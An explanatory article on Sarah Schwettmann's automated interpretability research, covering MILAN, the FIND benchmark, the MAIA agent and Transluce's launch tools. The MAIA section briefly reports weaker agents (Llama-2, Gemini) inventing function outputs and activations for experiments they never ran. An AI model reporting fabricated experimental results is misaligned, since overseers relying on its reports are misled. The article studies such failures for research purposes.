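# Sarah Schwettmann's work on automated interpretability, from MIT to Transluce

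## Describing neurons in words and testing the descriptions: Schwettmann's work at MIT to 2023

Sarah Schwettmann researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks and why they behave as they do. She specializes in automated interpretability, which uses AI models to do part of the explaining that people would otherwise do by hand. She co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that started in 2024, and is its chief scientist. Before that, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she worked on a system that writes short descriptions of individual units in a network, and then on a benchmark for testing whether such descriptions are correct.

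Schwettmann did her PhD in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, advised by the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba. Her thesis, *Generalizable Representations for Vision in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, is about the gap between human perception and the representations inside generative models. She then did research at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. In a short biography, she says she studies representations in artificial "(and previously, biological)" neural networks.

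### What a neuron description is

A neural network passes its input through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, for each input. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a scene classifier whose activation is high on grass near animals and low on grass without animals. To find such a pattern, a researcher runs a large set of images through the network, selects those that produce the neuron's highest activations (its exemplars) and looks for what they have in common. That common feature, here "grass near animals", is the neuron's description.

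Describing neurons by hand is slow. For that paper, the team paid online workers to write 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, three for each neuron. GPT-2 XL, a language model that was already small and old by 2023, has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Interpretability also takes human work beyond labeling. In her 2024 research statement, *Using AI Systems to Understand AI Systems*, Schwettmann writes that anyone with a new question about a model has to form hypotheses, design a dataset to test them and then refine them, so uses of interpretability are "bottlenecked by the need for human labor".

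Earlier automatic methods, such as NetDissect from Torralba's group, compared a neuron's exemplars with a fixed list of concepts and picked the best match, so they could not identify any concept missing from the list.

### MILAN: from exemplars to a phrase in one pass

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) generates a phrase to describe a neuron instead of choosing from a list. Evan Hernandez is the first author, and Schwettmann is second of six in the publication list of the group at MIT CSAIL.

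The method starts from the set of image patches on which neuron $f_i$ exceeds a threshold:

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

In practice the team kept 15 images per neuron, with a mask over each to mark where the activation was above the neuron's 99th percentile. MILAN then looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information with those exemplars:

$$\mathrm{MILAN}(f_i) = \arg\max_d \; \log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$$

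Here $p(d \mid E_i)$ is the probability that a person who saw these regions would write $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write $d$ for any neuron. The subtraction favors phrases that are specific to this neuron. If people would write "objects" 5% of the time both for these regions and for a random neuron, the score is $\log 1 = 0$. If they would write "grass near animals" 2% of the time for these regions and 0.01% of the time for a random neuron, the score is $\log 200$, about 5.3. The second phrase therefore scores higher, even though people are less likely to write it for these regions.

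At full weight, the subtraction also lowers the scores of ordinary words like "the", and the output is no longer good English. So the team gave the second term a smaller weight, $\log p(d \mid E_i) - \lambda \log p(d)$ with $\lambda = 0.2$, and used this score only to rank the 50 candidates left by a search for likely captions. With the invented numbers above, "grass near animals" still scores higher, at −2.07 against −2.40. The team trained two models on the 60,000 human descriptions, an image captioner to estimate $p(d \mid E_i)$ and a small language model to estimate $p(d)$.

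On four networks held out of training, MILAN's phrases agreed with human descriptions better than NetDissect's did, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25 on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. The agreement was still modest, and MILAN labelled one neuron "noodle dishes" though its exemplars included brass instruments, and a sea-life neuron "similar color patterns". *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, adds that the need for a hand-labelled dataset limits MILAN on tasks outside that dataset. Hernandez and colleagues themselves called the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

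### How far to trust such a phrase

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI took a similar approach to language models, using GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from text exemplars. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) evaluated these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Much of their criticism applies to any method that describes a neuron in a phrase based on a handful of exemplars, though they did not test MILAN.

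They first treated each description as a prediction that the neuron activates on all the strings that fit it and on no others. They tested 300 neurons whose descriptions were in the top 0.6% on OpenAI's own score. Of the strings that fit the description, 64% activated the neuron, and of the strings that activated the neuron, 50% fit the description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a test sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

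Descriptions this loose had scored so well before because OpenAI's score used ten text excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake rarely lowers the score.

Huang and colleagues then tested the descriptions as causal claims. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", overwriting its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They swapped activations this way in groups of neurons with related descriptions. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. They had more effect on numbers, but even there, neurons chosen simply by their correlation with the target words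 had far more.

The causal objection applies less to MILAN, because Hernandez and colleagues did intervene on a network. They trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct label written in the corner, then tested it on pictures with random labels written there. Accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined, and deleting 13 of those units raised accuracy by 4.9 points (3.1 if the test pictures were not used to decide when to stop deleting). Deleting units without regard to their descriptions gained less than one point. The descriptions therefore identified units that, as a group, had a causal role in one network with a flaw the researchers had planted, but this does not show that each description is accurate.

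### FIND: functions with a known answer

All these scores share a problem, which is that nobody knows the correct description in a real network. Researchers therefore rely on human judgment or on a model's evaluation of its own work. In *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by writing the functions themselves, so they knew the correct descriptions. FIND has 2,275 small functions that imitate things researchers have found inside networks. The system explaining a function can only give it inputs and read the outputs.

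- **Numeric functions (1,000).** Lines, sines, square roots and so on. In 15% of cases random noise sits on top of the output. A further 15% have a corrupted region, an interval inside or outside which noise replaces the true values. Some are small neural networks that only approximate the formula, and 15% are sums or products of two simpler functions.
- **String functions (1,000).** Reversing a word, capitalising it, replacing a letter. Most (70%) apply one such operation to the result of another.
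- **Entities (200).** Synthetic neurons, each of which returns a value near 1 for words related to a concept, such as plants and botany, and near 0 for other words. Sixty of them respond to either of two concepts.
- **Relations (75).** Factual mappings such as gemstone to colour. There are 25, and each also comes in two versions with an exception built in.

An open language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the last two kinds of function. For an entity function, the team instructs it to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if not. The function's output is $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. This mostly works, as words that people had tied to a concept averaged 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08. But the model's outputs are slightly unreliable as correct answers. Related words averaged only 0.38 for "hiking" and 0.40 for "proteins",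 and on relations Vicuna gave the right answer 91.2% of the time.

The scoring depends on the kind of function. For numeric functions the explainer must write code $g$ that reproduces the true function $f$ on the range from −128 to 128, and it succeeds if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

For string functions, the team runs the explainer's code on ten test strings and checks for exact matches. The team also fine-tuned a version of Vicuna to evaluate descriptions in words of string, entity and relation functions. Ten times per function, this evaluator is given the description and three input-output pairs, one from the true function and two from other functions, and has to choose the pair that fits (for entities, it chooses among single words instead). Guessing would get a third of the choices right. On entities and relations, the evaluator's scores closely tracked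 those of human judges, with rank correlations around 0.9.

The same paper introduced the automated interpretability agent (AIA), a language model that chooses inputs, runs them through a system, observes the outputs and revises its explanation. Schwettmann says in her research statement that she introduced these agents; the paper lists her and Tamar Rott Shaham as equal first authors. In one run, GPT-4 tested an unknown function on "car" (0.98), "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (almost zero). It then tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (zero), and concluded that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles, when the hidden concept was road transport.

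### One function, step by step

One example is a relation that maps a country to its capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The agent knows from its instructions that the usual rule may fail for some inputs and that it should describe those inputs.

Suppose the agent first tries "dog", "Einstein" and "Japan" and gets "undefined", "undefined" and "Tokyo". The function returns "undefined" for anything that isn't a country, so that output alone doesn't indicate an exception. The agent then tries France, Egypt and Mexico, gets Paris, Cairo and Mexico City, and has a rule that fits every result so far. If it stops here, it misses the exception for South America, which has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries. Ten countries drawn at random would include none of those 12 about half the time.

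If the agent does try Brazil and gets "undefined", it needs to test more countries, because a single odd result could be a glitch in Vicuna. The same result for Peru and Argentina would show that it isn't a glitch. Mexico gave a normal answer, so the exception can't be all of Latin America. If Suriname, where people speak Dutch, also returned "undefined", the exception couldn't be limited to countries that speak Spanish or Portuguese. Only after these tests can the agent write "countries to capitals, except in South America" with any confidence.

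Schwettmann and colleagues report that the agent almost always failed to uncover the exception, which they attribute to too little sampling. This had little effect on the scores, because only two of the ten choices for such a function involve the exception. An agent that wrote "maps countries to capitals" could get both wrong and still score 0.8. Across all 75 relations, an agent that got every general rule right and missed every exception could average about 0.87. The evaluator scored relations with an exception slightly higher than those without.

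Something similar can happen with numbers. One of the paper's functions drops from 9.7 to 0.7 near $x = 5.7$. GPT-4 sampled every whole number from −50 to 50, so its data included the drop, but it described the drop as lying between −6 and 0. The formula above still gives its code an error of about 0.04, which easily counts as a success.

### Results

The team compared three methods. In the first, the agent chose all its own inputs. In the second, the same language model wrote a description from ten given words and their outputs, without running experiments. In the third, the agent started with the ten words and then chose more inputs itself. The paper labels the second method MILAN because it works in one pass from exemplars, but it isn't the 2022 captioning model of that name.

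| Success rate on | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b | Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric functions, agent's code | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Strings, agent's code | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Strings, agent's words | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Entities, agent alone | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Entities, ten given words only | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Entities, agent starting from the ten words | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
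| Relations, agent alone | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Relations, ten given words only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Relations, agent starting from the ten words | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

According to the paper's introduction, the agent outperforms non-interactive methods, but the results table is less favorable. On entities, GPT-4 running its own experiments did much worse than GPT-4 simply given ten words (0.56 against 0.89), and on relations it did only a little better. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agent, since two of the ten words came from a list that people had drawn up for the hidden concept, which is a large hint. Without those words, the agent tended to begin with ones like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no clue when the concept is arachnology or *The New York Times*. Experiments seem to help most when the agent is also given the ten words, a combination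 that reached 0.92 on relations. Llama-2 often ran no experiments and made up the function's outputs.

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. No single row of the results gives that figure, and scores differ widely between rows. GPT-4 scored 0.82 on string functions when the evaluator judged its words and 0.23 when its code had to match exactly. The researchers conclude that the descriptions capture a function's global behaviour but miss local detail. Their scoring penalizes missed detail only lightly, so the descriptions were probably somewhat worse than the scores suggest. They also call FIND a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities, because it does not measure whether an explainer can say something useful about a real model. They suggested giving the agent better tools, an approach they took a year later with MAIA,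 their agent for vision models.

### What newer models can do

These scores are for 2023 models, and there seem to be no published FIND results for later ones. In a similar test, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o hidden programs, formal languages and equations. The model stopped improving after about ten examples when it only read random input-output pairs, but kept improving when it chose its own queries. It also did better choosing queries than GPT-4o did when given the same queries and answers to read. This is cleaner evidence for letting the explainer run its own experiments than anything in the FIND table.

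The models of late 2026 are far more capable. In *Unsatz* (2026), which tests whether a model can work out a hidden system by experiment, GPT-6 Astra solved 30 of 48 systems that change over time and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 22, while classical fitting methods solved 4. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild a digital circuit by probing its pins. Claude Opus 5.5 passed completely in 14 of 36 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 12. Both tasks look much harder than reversing a string, so the 48% is best read as specific to GPT-4.

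Descriptions of the parts of real networks are still hard to check, partly because the correct descriptions aren't known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) applies FIND's idea to 84 small transformers with known inner workings, which an agent can inspect and intervene on. The best model identified the overall task in 83% of cases, but no model scored above 0.59 out of 1 for its descriptions of single components. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but went wrong when testing them.

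For circuits in ordinary trained models, the only answers to check against are those that human researchers have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, Torralba and Jacob Andreas from the FIND paper, had an agent redo six published analyses. It did about as well as a model that read a fixed set of results in one pass. But they found signs that the model had memorized at least one of the published answers, and that some of those answers were doubtful. One component, which the literature describes as attending to the previous word, gave that word its highest attention in only 42% of 150 examples.

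## MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on vision models, 2024

The agent in FIND could only input words or numbers to a function and read the output. Its successor, MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), studies vision models and can create and edit the pictures it tests them on. Tamar Rott Shaham and Schwettmann share first authorship of the MAIA paper, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Their coauthors are Franklin Wang, Achyuta Rajaram, Evan Hernandez, Jacob Andreas and Antonio Torralba.

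### How MAIA works

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. The researchers give it a question, such as what a particular neuron responds to, and the documentation for a small Python library. GPT-4V writes a program, and the system runs it and returns the results. GPT-4V then writes another program, and the process repeats until it reaches an answer.

The library has two parts. The `System` class loads the subject model and calls the unit under study. For each picture it returns the unit's highest activation, plus a copy of the picture with everything darkened except the region that caused it. The `Tools` class holds the experimental equipment:

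- `dataset_exemplars` finds the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.
- `text2image` generates pictures from written prompts, using the image model Stable Diffusion.
- `edit_images` generates a picture and then changes it according to an instruction, such as replacing a dog with a cat.
- `describe_images` and `summarize_images` show pictures to a fresh copy of GPT-4V. This copy knows nothing of the hypotheses so far, so it can't read them into the results.
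- `log_experiment` saves results. MAIA can't see unsaved results in later rounds.

Unlike MILAN, MAIA doesn't need to be trained for each new subject model or task. When describing neurons, it is instructed to list several hypotheses and keep testing until it has confirmed or rejected each one.

In one of the paper's examples, MAIA generates a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether a neuron responds to it in both settings. As an invented illustration, suppose a neuron's exemplars are all photographs of dogs in bow ties, with activations around 9. They fit "dogs", "bow ties" and "dogs wearing bow ties" equally well, so a method that uses only exemplars can't distinguish between these labels. MAIA can generate a dog without a bow tie (activation 1) and a child with one (8.5), which leaves only "bow ties". It can then replace the bow tie in the child's picture with a plain shirt. If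 the activation falls to 1, the bow tie was the cause. Finally, MAIA might test a necktie (2) and a hair ribbon tied in a bow (8), and revise its label to "fabric tied in a bow".

Editing also produces combinations that photographs almost never contain. In another experiment, MAIA adds antelope horns to a horse, which separates the effect of the horns from that of the rest of the antelope.

### Predicting activations on new pictures

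The team ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of these neurons, using MAIA's instructions and tools. They needed a median of seven rounds per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

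A good description should predict which new pictures will activate the neuron. To test this, the team had GPT-4 use each description to write seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. The descriptions came from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert, giving 42 prompts per neuron. For each description, a second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven of the 42 prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least. The image model DALL-E 3 generated the pictures, and the team averaged the neuron's activations on each set.

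Pooling the prompts is meant to catch incomplete descriptions. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to trains or dogs. Suppose it outputs 5 for either and 0 for anything else. If each description were tested only on its own prompts, "trains" would average 5 on its matching pictures and 0 on its unrelated ones, the same as the full description. But the pool may also contain dog prompts that came from a better description. If GPT-4 picks three of them as poor fits for "trains", the unrelated pictures average 2.1 and the gap shrinks.

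This only works if at least one of the three methods detected the dogs. Even then, GPT-4 could instead pick from the many buses and flowers in the pool. In the results below, MAIA and MILAN have almost the same averages on unrelated pictures for ResNet and CLIP, so the pooling probably exposed few omissions that only one of them made.

| Average activation, matching / unrelated pictures | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
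|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| Human experts (a quarter of the neurons) | 4.15 / 1.34 | 1.97 / −0.23 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

Some of the DINO averages don't match the paper's figures for each layer. When weighted by the number of neurons per layer, MAIA's average on unrelated pictures is −0.22, not 0.54. The experts' averages are roughly 2.7 and −0.5, which would put them well ahead of MAIA.

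MAIA beats MILAN on all three models. CLIP-Dissect is an earlier method that uses CLIP to pick a label in one pass, without running experiments. On the measure that matters, the gap between matching and unrelated pictures, it is slightly ahead of MAIA on ResNet (2.23 against 2.17) and CLIP (1.81 against 1.66), but far behind on DINO.

Nearly all of MAIA's lead over MILAN on ResNet comes from the last group of layers, where MAIA averages 7.10 on matching pictures against MILAN's 5.41. In earlier layers the two are about level. Neither the two systems nor the human experts seem able to describe some early neurons well. In the first group of CLIP layers that the team tested, pictures matching the experts' descriptions activated the neurons less than unrelated pictures did (1.65 against 2.15). A short phrase about what is in a picture may be the wrong kind of description for these neurons.

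Raw averages also give more weight to neurons that output large numbers. When the team rescaled each neuron's outputs by its own range, the experts were further ahead on ResNet (2.34 against MAIA's 1.63) and MAIA was further ahead on CLIP (1.9 against 1.4).

In a separate test of whether the descriptions help people, crowdworkers read a description and tried to pick which of four sets of images strongly activates the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

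| Correct choices with descriptions from | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| MAIA | 79% | 67% | 65% |
| Human experts | 85% | 81% | 70% |

These images were real photographs, and the experts ranked first on all three models. The paper's abstract calls MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of experts, which seems fair for CLIP but too favorable to MAIA for the other two.

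### Synthetic vision neurons

As in FIND, the team also built synthetic test neurons that respond to known concepts. Each combines an object detector that can search a picture for any phrase with a second model that outlines what the detector finds. The neuron returns the outlined region, and its activation is the detector's confidence. Of the 85 neurons, some respond to one concept, such as stripes; some respond to either of two, such as trains or instruments; and some respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

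Crowdworkers saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the better match. In the paper's example, the concept is "tail" and the descriptions are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Crowdworkers preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the human expert's in 53%. They preferred the expert's description to MILAN's in 83%.

The concepts came from the human descriptions that MILAN was trained on, so the choice of concepts probably didn't favor MAIA. But the judges only picked the better description, so the test doesn't show how often MAIA was right. The synthetic neurons are also simpler than many real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that their detector can't imitate neurons that respond to edges or to the spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

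### How much the tools matter

The team removed some of MAIA's tools to see what each contributed. On average, MAIA did worse with only exemplars or only generated pictures than with both, but the loss varied a lot between models. On ResNet, its matching pictures averaged 3.53 with exemplars alone and 3.56 with Stable Diffusion. On CLIP, the averages were 2.34 and 3.62, so generating pictures mattered much more there.

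Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better image generator, raised the averages to 4.64 on ResNet and 4.34 on CLIP, though on DINO they fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.88. The researchers conclude that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its skill in using them. That may be right, but DALL-E 3 also generated the images used for scoring, which may have given MAIA an advantage when it experimented with DALL-E 3 images.

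### Two uses beyond describing neurons

The most convincing result in the paper involves a classifier that relied partly on image backgrounds. The team trained ResNet-18, a small network, to recognize four dog breeds in a dataset where each breed tends to appear against a particular kind of background. The pairings change in the test images, so a network that has partly learned "snow" instead of a breed will misclassify some of them. This one classified 73.1% correctly.

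The researchers used ℓ1 regularization, which pushes the weights of less useful units to zero, to pick 50 of the 512 units in the final layer. They then had MAIA decide whether each one responded to a single breed whatever the background. They told MAIA what a spurious feature is but not which backgrounds went with which breeds, so it often tested units on generated images of all four breeds in different surroundings. MAIA kept 22 units, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those, still using the biased images.

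| Units used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All final-layer units | 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 chosen statistically | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Statistical choice | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's one-pass descriptions | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Statistical choice, using balanced images | 22 | 86.5% |

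When GPT-4V, which also powers MAIA, only described exemplars, the units chosen from its descriptions did no better than random ones. Letting it run experiments added almost 15 points. This comparison is better evidence that experiments help than the activation scores are, because it measures whether the choice of units improves the network's performance.

The result comes from one network and one dataset, and the conditions were favorable. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the dataset and MAIA generated its test images with version 1.5, so they probably looked much like the training images. MAIA had no balanced images from the dataset, but it could in effect make its own.

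The second use was a search for biases in ResNet-152. MAIA treats the classifier's probability for one class as the unit to study, and looks for pictures of that class that get unusually low probabilities. For some classes, such as flagpole, it found no such weakness. The team calls the search exploratory and says it finds only broad categories of failure. They don't report how many of the biases MAIA found are real, so the results show that it can do the task but not how well.

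### Where MAIA goes wrong

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs a person to steer it and catch its mistakes, which commonly include confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any exemplar had. It then stopped and gave a description specific to that picture, without checking whether something more general would explain the response.

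The instructions may have encouraged this by telling MAIA to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in earlier experiments. But a low activation is often more informative, since it can show that a hypothesis is wrong. In the bow tie example, the dog without a bow tie is useful because the neuron barely responds to it.

The image tools cause other errors. Stable Diffusion might add a flag when MAIA prompts it for a flagpole without one, and the editing tool often fails to remove an object or changes too much of the picture. The team therefore instructed MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them, which helped but didn't solve the problem. If MAIA doesn't detect that a picture is wrong, it interprets the result as if the picture matched its instructions.

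MAIA did much worse when weaker models replaced GPT-4V. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and the open model LLaVA-Next tended to describe the pictures without revising their hypotheses. Both also copied the documentation's sample code, which uses "a dog standing on the grass". Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated.

Better models should fix much of this. Current ones are far less likely to invent a result or copy sample code, and better image generators make the experiments more reliable. Small samples are partly due to cost, which keeps falling. Some of the restrictions were engineering limitations, and *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) removes several. Its agent, SAIA, builds on MAIA's library but can write code more freely, reuse variables from earlier experiments and run on newer models such as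 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But a better model doesn't change what the experiments measure. To describe a neuron, MAIA changes images and observes how the neuron responds, without testing how changing the neuron would affect the network. In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) apply two of Huang and colleagues' criticisms to MAIA: predicting activations isn't enough without interventions on the network, and very vague explanations can score well. They think the hard problems are mostly conceptual, because nobody knows which units to interpret or what form an explanation should take.

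The dog-breed experiment partly answers the first criticism, because removing units changed the classifier's accuracy. There is no similar evidence for the neuron descriptions. This gap is common in the field. For example, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) also evaluates only explanations of what activates a neuron, and leaves the neuron's effect on the model's output to future work.

### Testing and using such agents since 2024

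Haklay and colleagues later tested an agent that ran on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, and made about 14 tool calls for each model component it studied. It didn't clearly beat one-pass methods, which suggests that a stronger model isn't enough. One reason for this result may be the scoring, which compares final answers with published ones and gives no credit for a well-designed experiment.

Because the model had memorized at least one of the published analyses, Haklay and colleagues also tested whether the agent used its experimental evidence. On the task from that analysis, they mixed the real results with shuffled ones. The agent's scores barely changed at first but fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded about 70%. So the agent was relying largely on the experiments, though memory may have helped it cope with milder noise.

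They then tried a test that needs no published answer. It scores groupings of attention heads, the components that move information between words. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the size of the change serves as a distance between them. A grouping scores higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when it puts heads with small distances together.

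Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. Groupings by human researchers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent found some real structure, but usually less than people did. The test has the advantage of intervening on the model itself, but it checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

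Scores that depend on a language model's judgment have a different weakness. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored data from tests of text features, in which a model uses an explanation to judge whether the marked words in a passage activate the feature. On every such dataset it measured, a simple rule that ignored the explanation beat the language models that had read it, because the way researchers built the examples gave away the answers. The paper recommends reporting the best such rule's result beside every score. It didn't test agents, and MAIA's main score is less exposed to this problem because it uses the neuron's actual activations.

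Other researchers have also started to use MAIA's method as one step in a larger system. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to build classifiers that rely on a small number of concepts a person can inspect. The system starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns found inside a trained model and adds them to a simple classifier one at a time, each time choosing the pattern that best explains where the classifier's predictions still differ from those of a more opaque one. An agent in the style of MAIA names the chosen patterns only at the end, generating or editing images to check, for example, whether a pattern follows color or shape.

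Stammer and colleagues consider this naming too resource-intensive for the whole pool but manageable for the few dozen patterns that remain. They treat the names as a first pass and want a person to check them. A few dozen names are easy to read, and the check can also catch cases where the classifier relies on a concept that only happens to go with the right answer, which can occur even when the name is correct.

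## Founding Transluce in 2024: the case for using AI to understand AI, and the first tools

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on MAIA when MIT publicized it in July 2024. He had not worked on the project. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, he said that scaling up such methods could be one of the most important routes to understanding and safely overseeing AI. On 23 October 2024, he and Schwettmann launched the nonprofit Transluce to do that. Steinhardt is its chief executive and Schwettmann its chief scientist, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, a page for applicants to a research training program.

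They launched Transluce with a letter signed "Jacob and Sarah" and three tools for studying language models: a database of neuron descriptions, an interface called Monitor, and investigator agents, which are models trained to find inputs that make a subject model behave in a specified way.

### The founders' argument

The argument for Transluce starts from the size of AI systems, and Schwettmann had made parts of it before the launch. In her 2024 research statement, she says that most people who use or provide models can't audit them in depth, because of the expert work involved. The letter she wrote with Steinhardt lists what an auditor would have to examine: activations that are megabytes of numbers with no obvious meaning, possible behaviors that multiply with the number of possible prompts, and training data on the scale of the internet.

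The second premise is that AI can do much of this work, and will do it better as models and computing power grow. In the same statement, Schwettmann describes her methods as ones that "improve as models themselves improve", and she told MIT CSAIL that she wanted tools for understanding AI to "keep pace with system scaling". In Transluce's letter, she and Steinhardt compare a person trying to understand an AI system to someone exploring a vast cavern while teams of AI agents map every crevice. They say using AI this way puts them on the right side of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that make use of more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. A model's size then becomes an advantage because it gives the agents more data to learn from.

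The third premise, from Schwettmann and Steinhardt's joint letter, is that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because safety can conflict with their commercial interests. Outsiders should therefore be able to use the auditing tools and check how well they work. In her own statement and her comments on MAIA, Schwettmann discusses making audits possible, but not who should carry them out.

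The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain because the models that need explaining are growing too. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that more capable explainer models wrote better descriptions. It also reported that the method worked poorly on larger subject models, so tools that improve with AI could still fall behind the models they are meant to explain.

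The third premise also has a practical limit. A reader commenting on the letter asked how the tools would work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights (the numbers that define the network) are not public. Anyone can send these models prompts and read the answers, but only their developers can look at their neurons. Of the three launch tools, only the investigator agents work without that access. Schwettmann and Steinhardt planned to start with models whose weights are public, and to approach companies and governments once others had vetted the tools.

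### Describing every neuron in Llama

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Transluce has since changed "Description" in the title to "Explanation". Schwettmann is the last of six authors and one of two corresponding authors.

These neurons' activations can be positive or negative, so the team described the two separately. One neuron's activations are lowest on text about Washington State and Portland and highest on text that mentions the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

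The method uses two language models. The explainer reads 10 to 20 exemplars, with the most strongly activating words marked, and writes a description. The simulator reads only that description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word, from 0 to 10. If the predictions match the real activations, the description is a good one. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

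$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \; \sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}$$

In an invented example, a neuron's activations on the five words of "Submissions are due September 1st" are 2, 0, 10, 5 and 3. From the description "phrases about deadlines", the simulator might predict 3, 0, 9, 5 and 3, which gives a correlation of 0.99. From "months and dates", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, which gives a correlation of exactly 0, even though the neuron responds somewhat to the date. The real scores pool every word of 25 excerpts, 20 on which the neuron is highly active and 5 chosen at random.

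The explainer doesn't need to be right on the first try. It writes 25 descriptions for each end of each neuron, from different selections of exemplars, and the team keeps the one with the highest score. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for a neuron whose exemplars include text in English, Russian and Italian:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
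| Particular capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |

The third candidate probably comes from words like "stable", which contain the right letters. Four of the five descriptions are nearly useless, but that doesn't matter much if the scoring can find the fifth.

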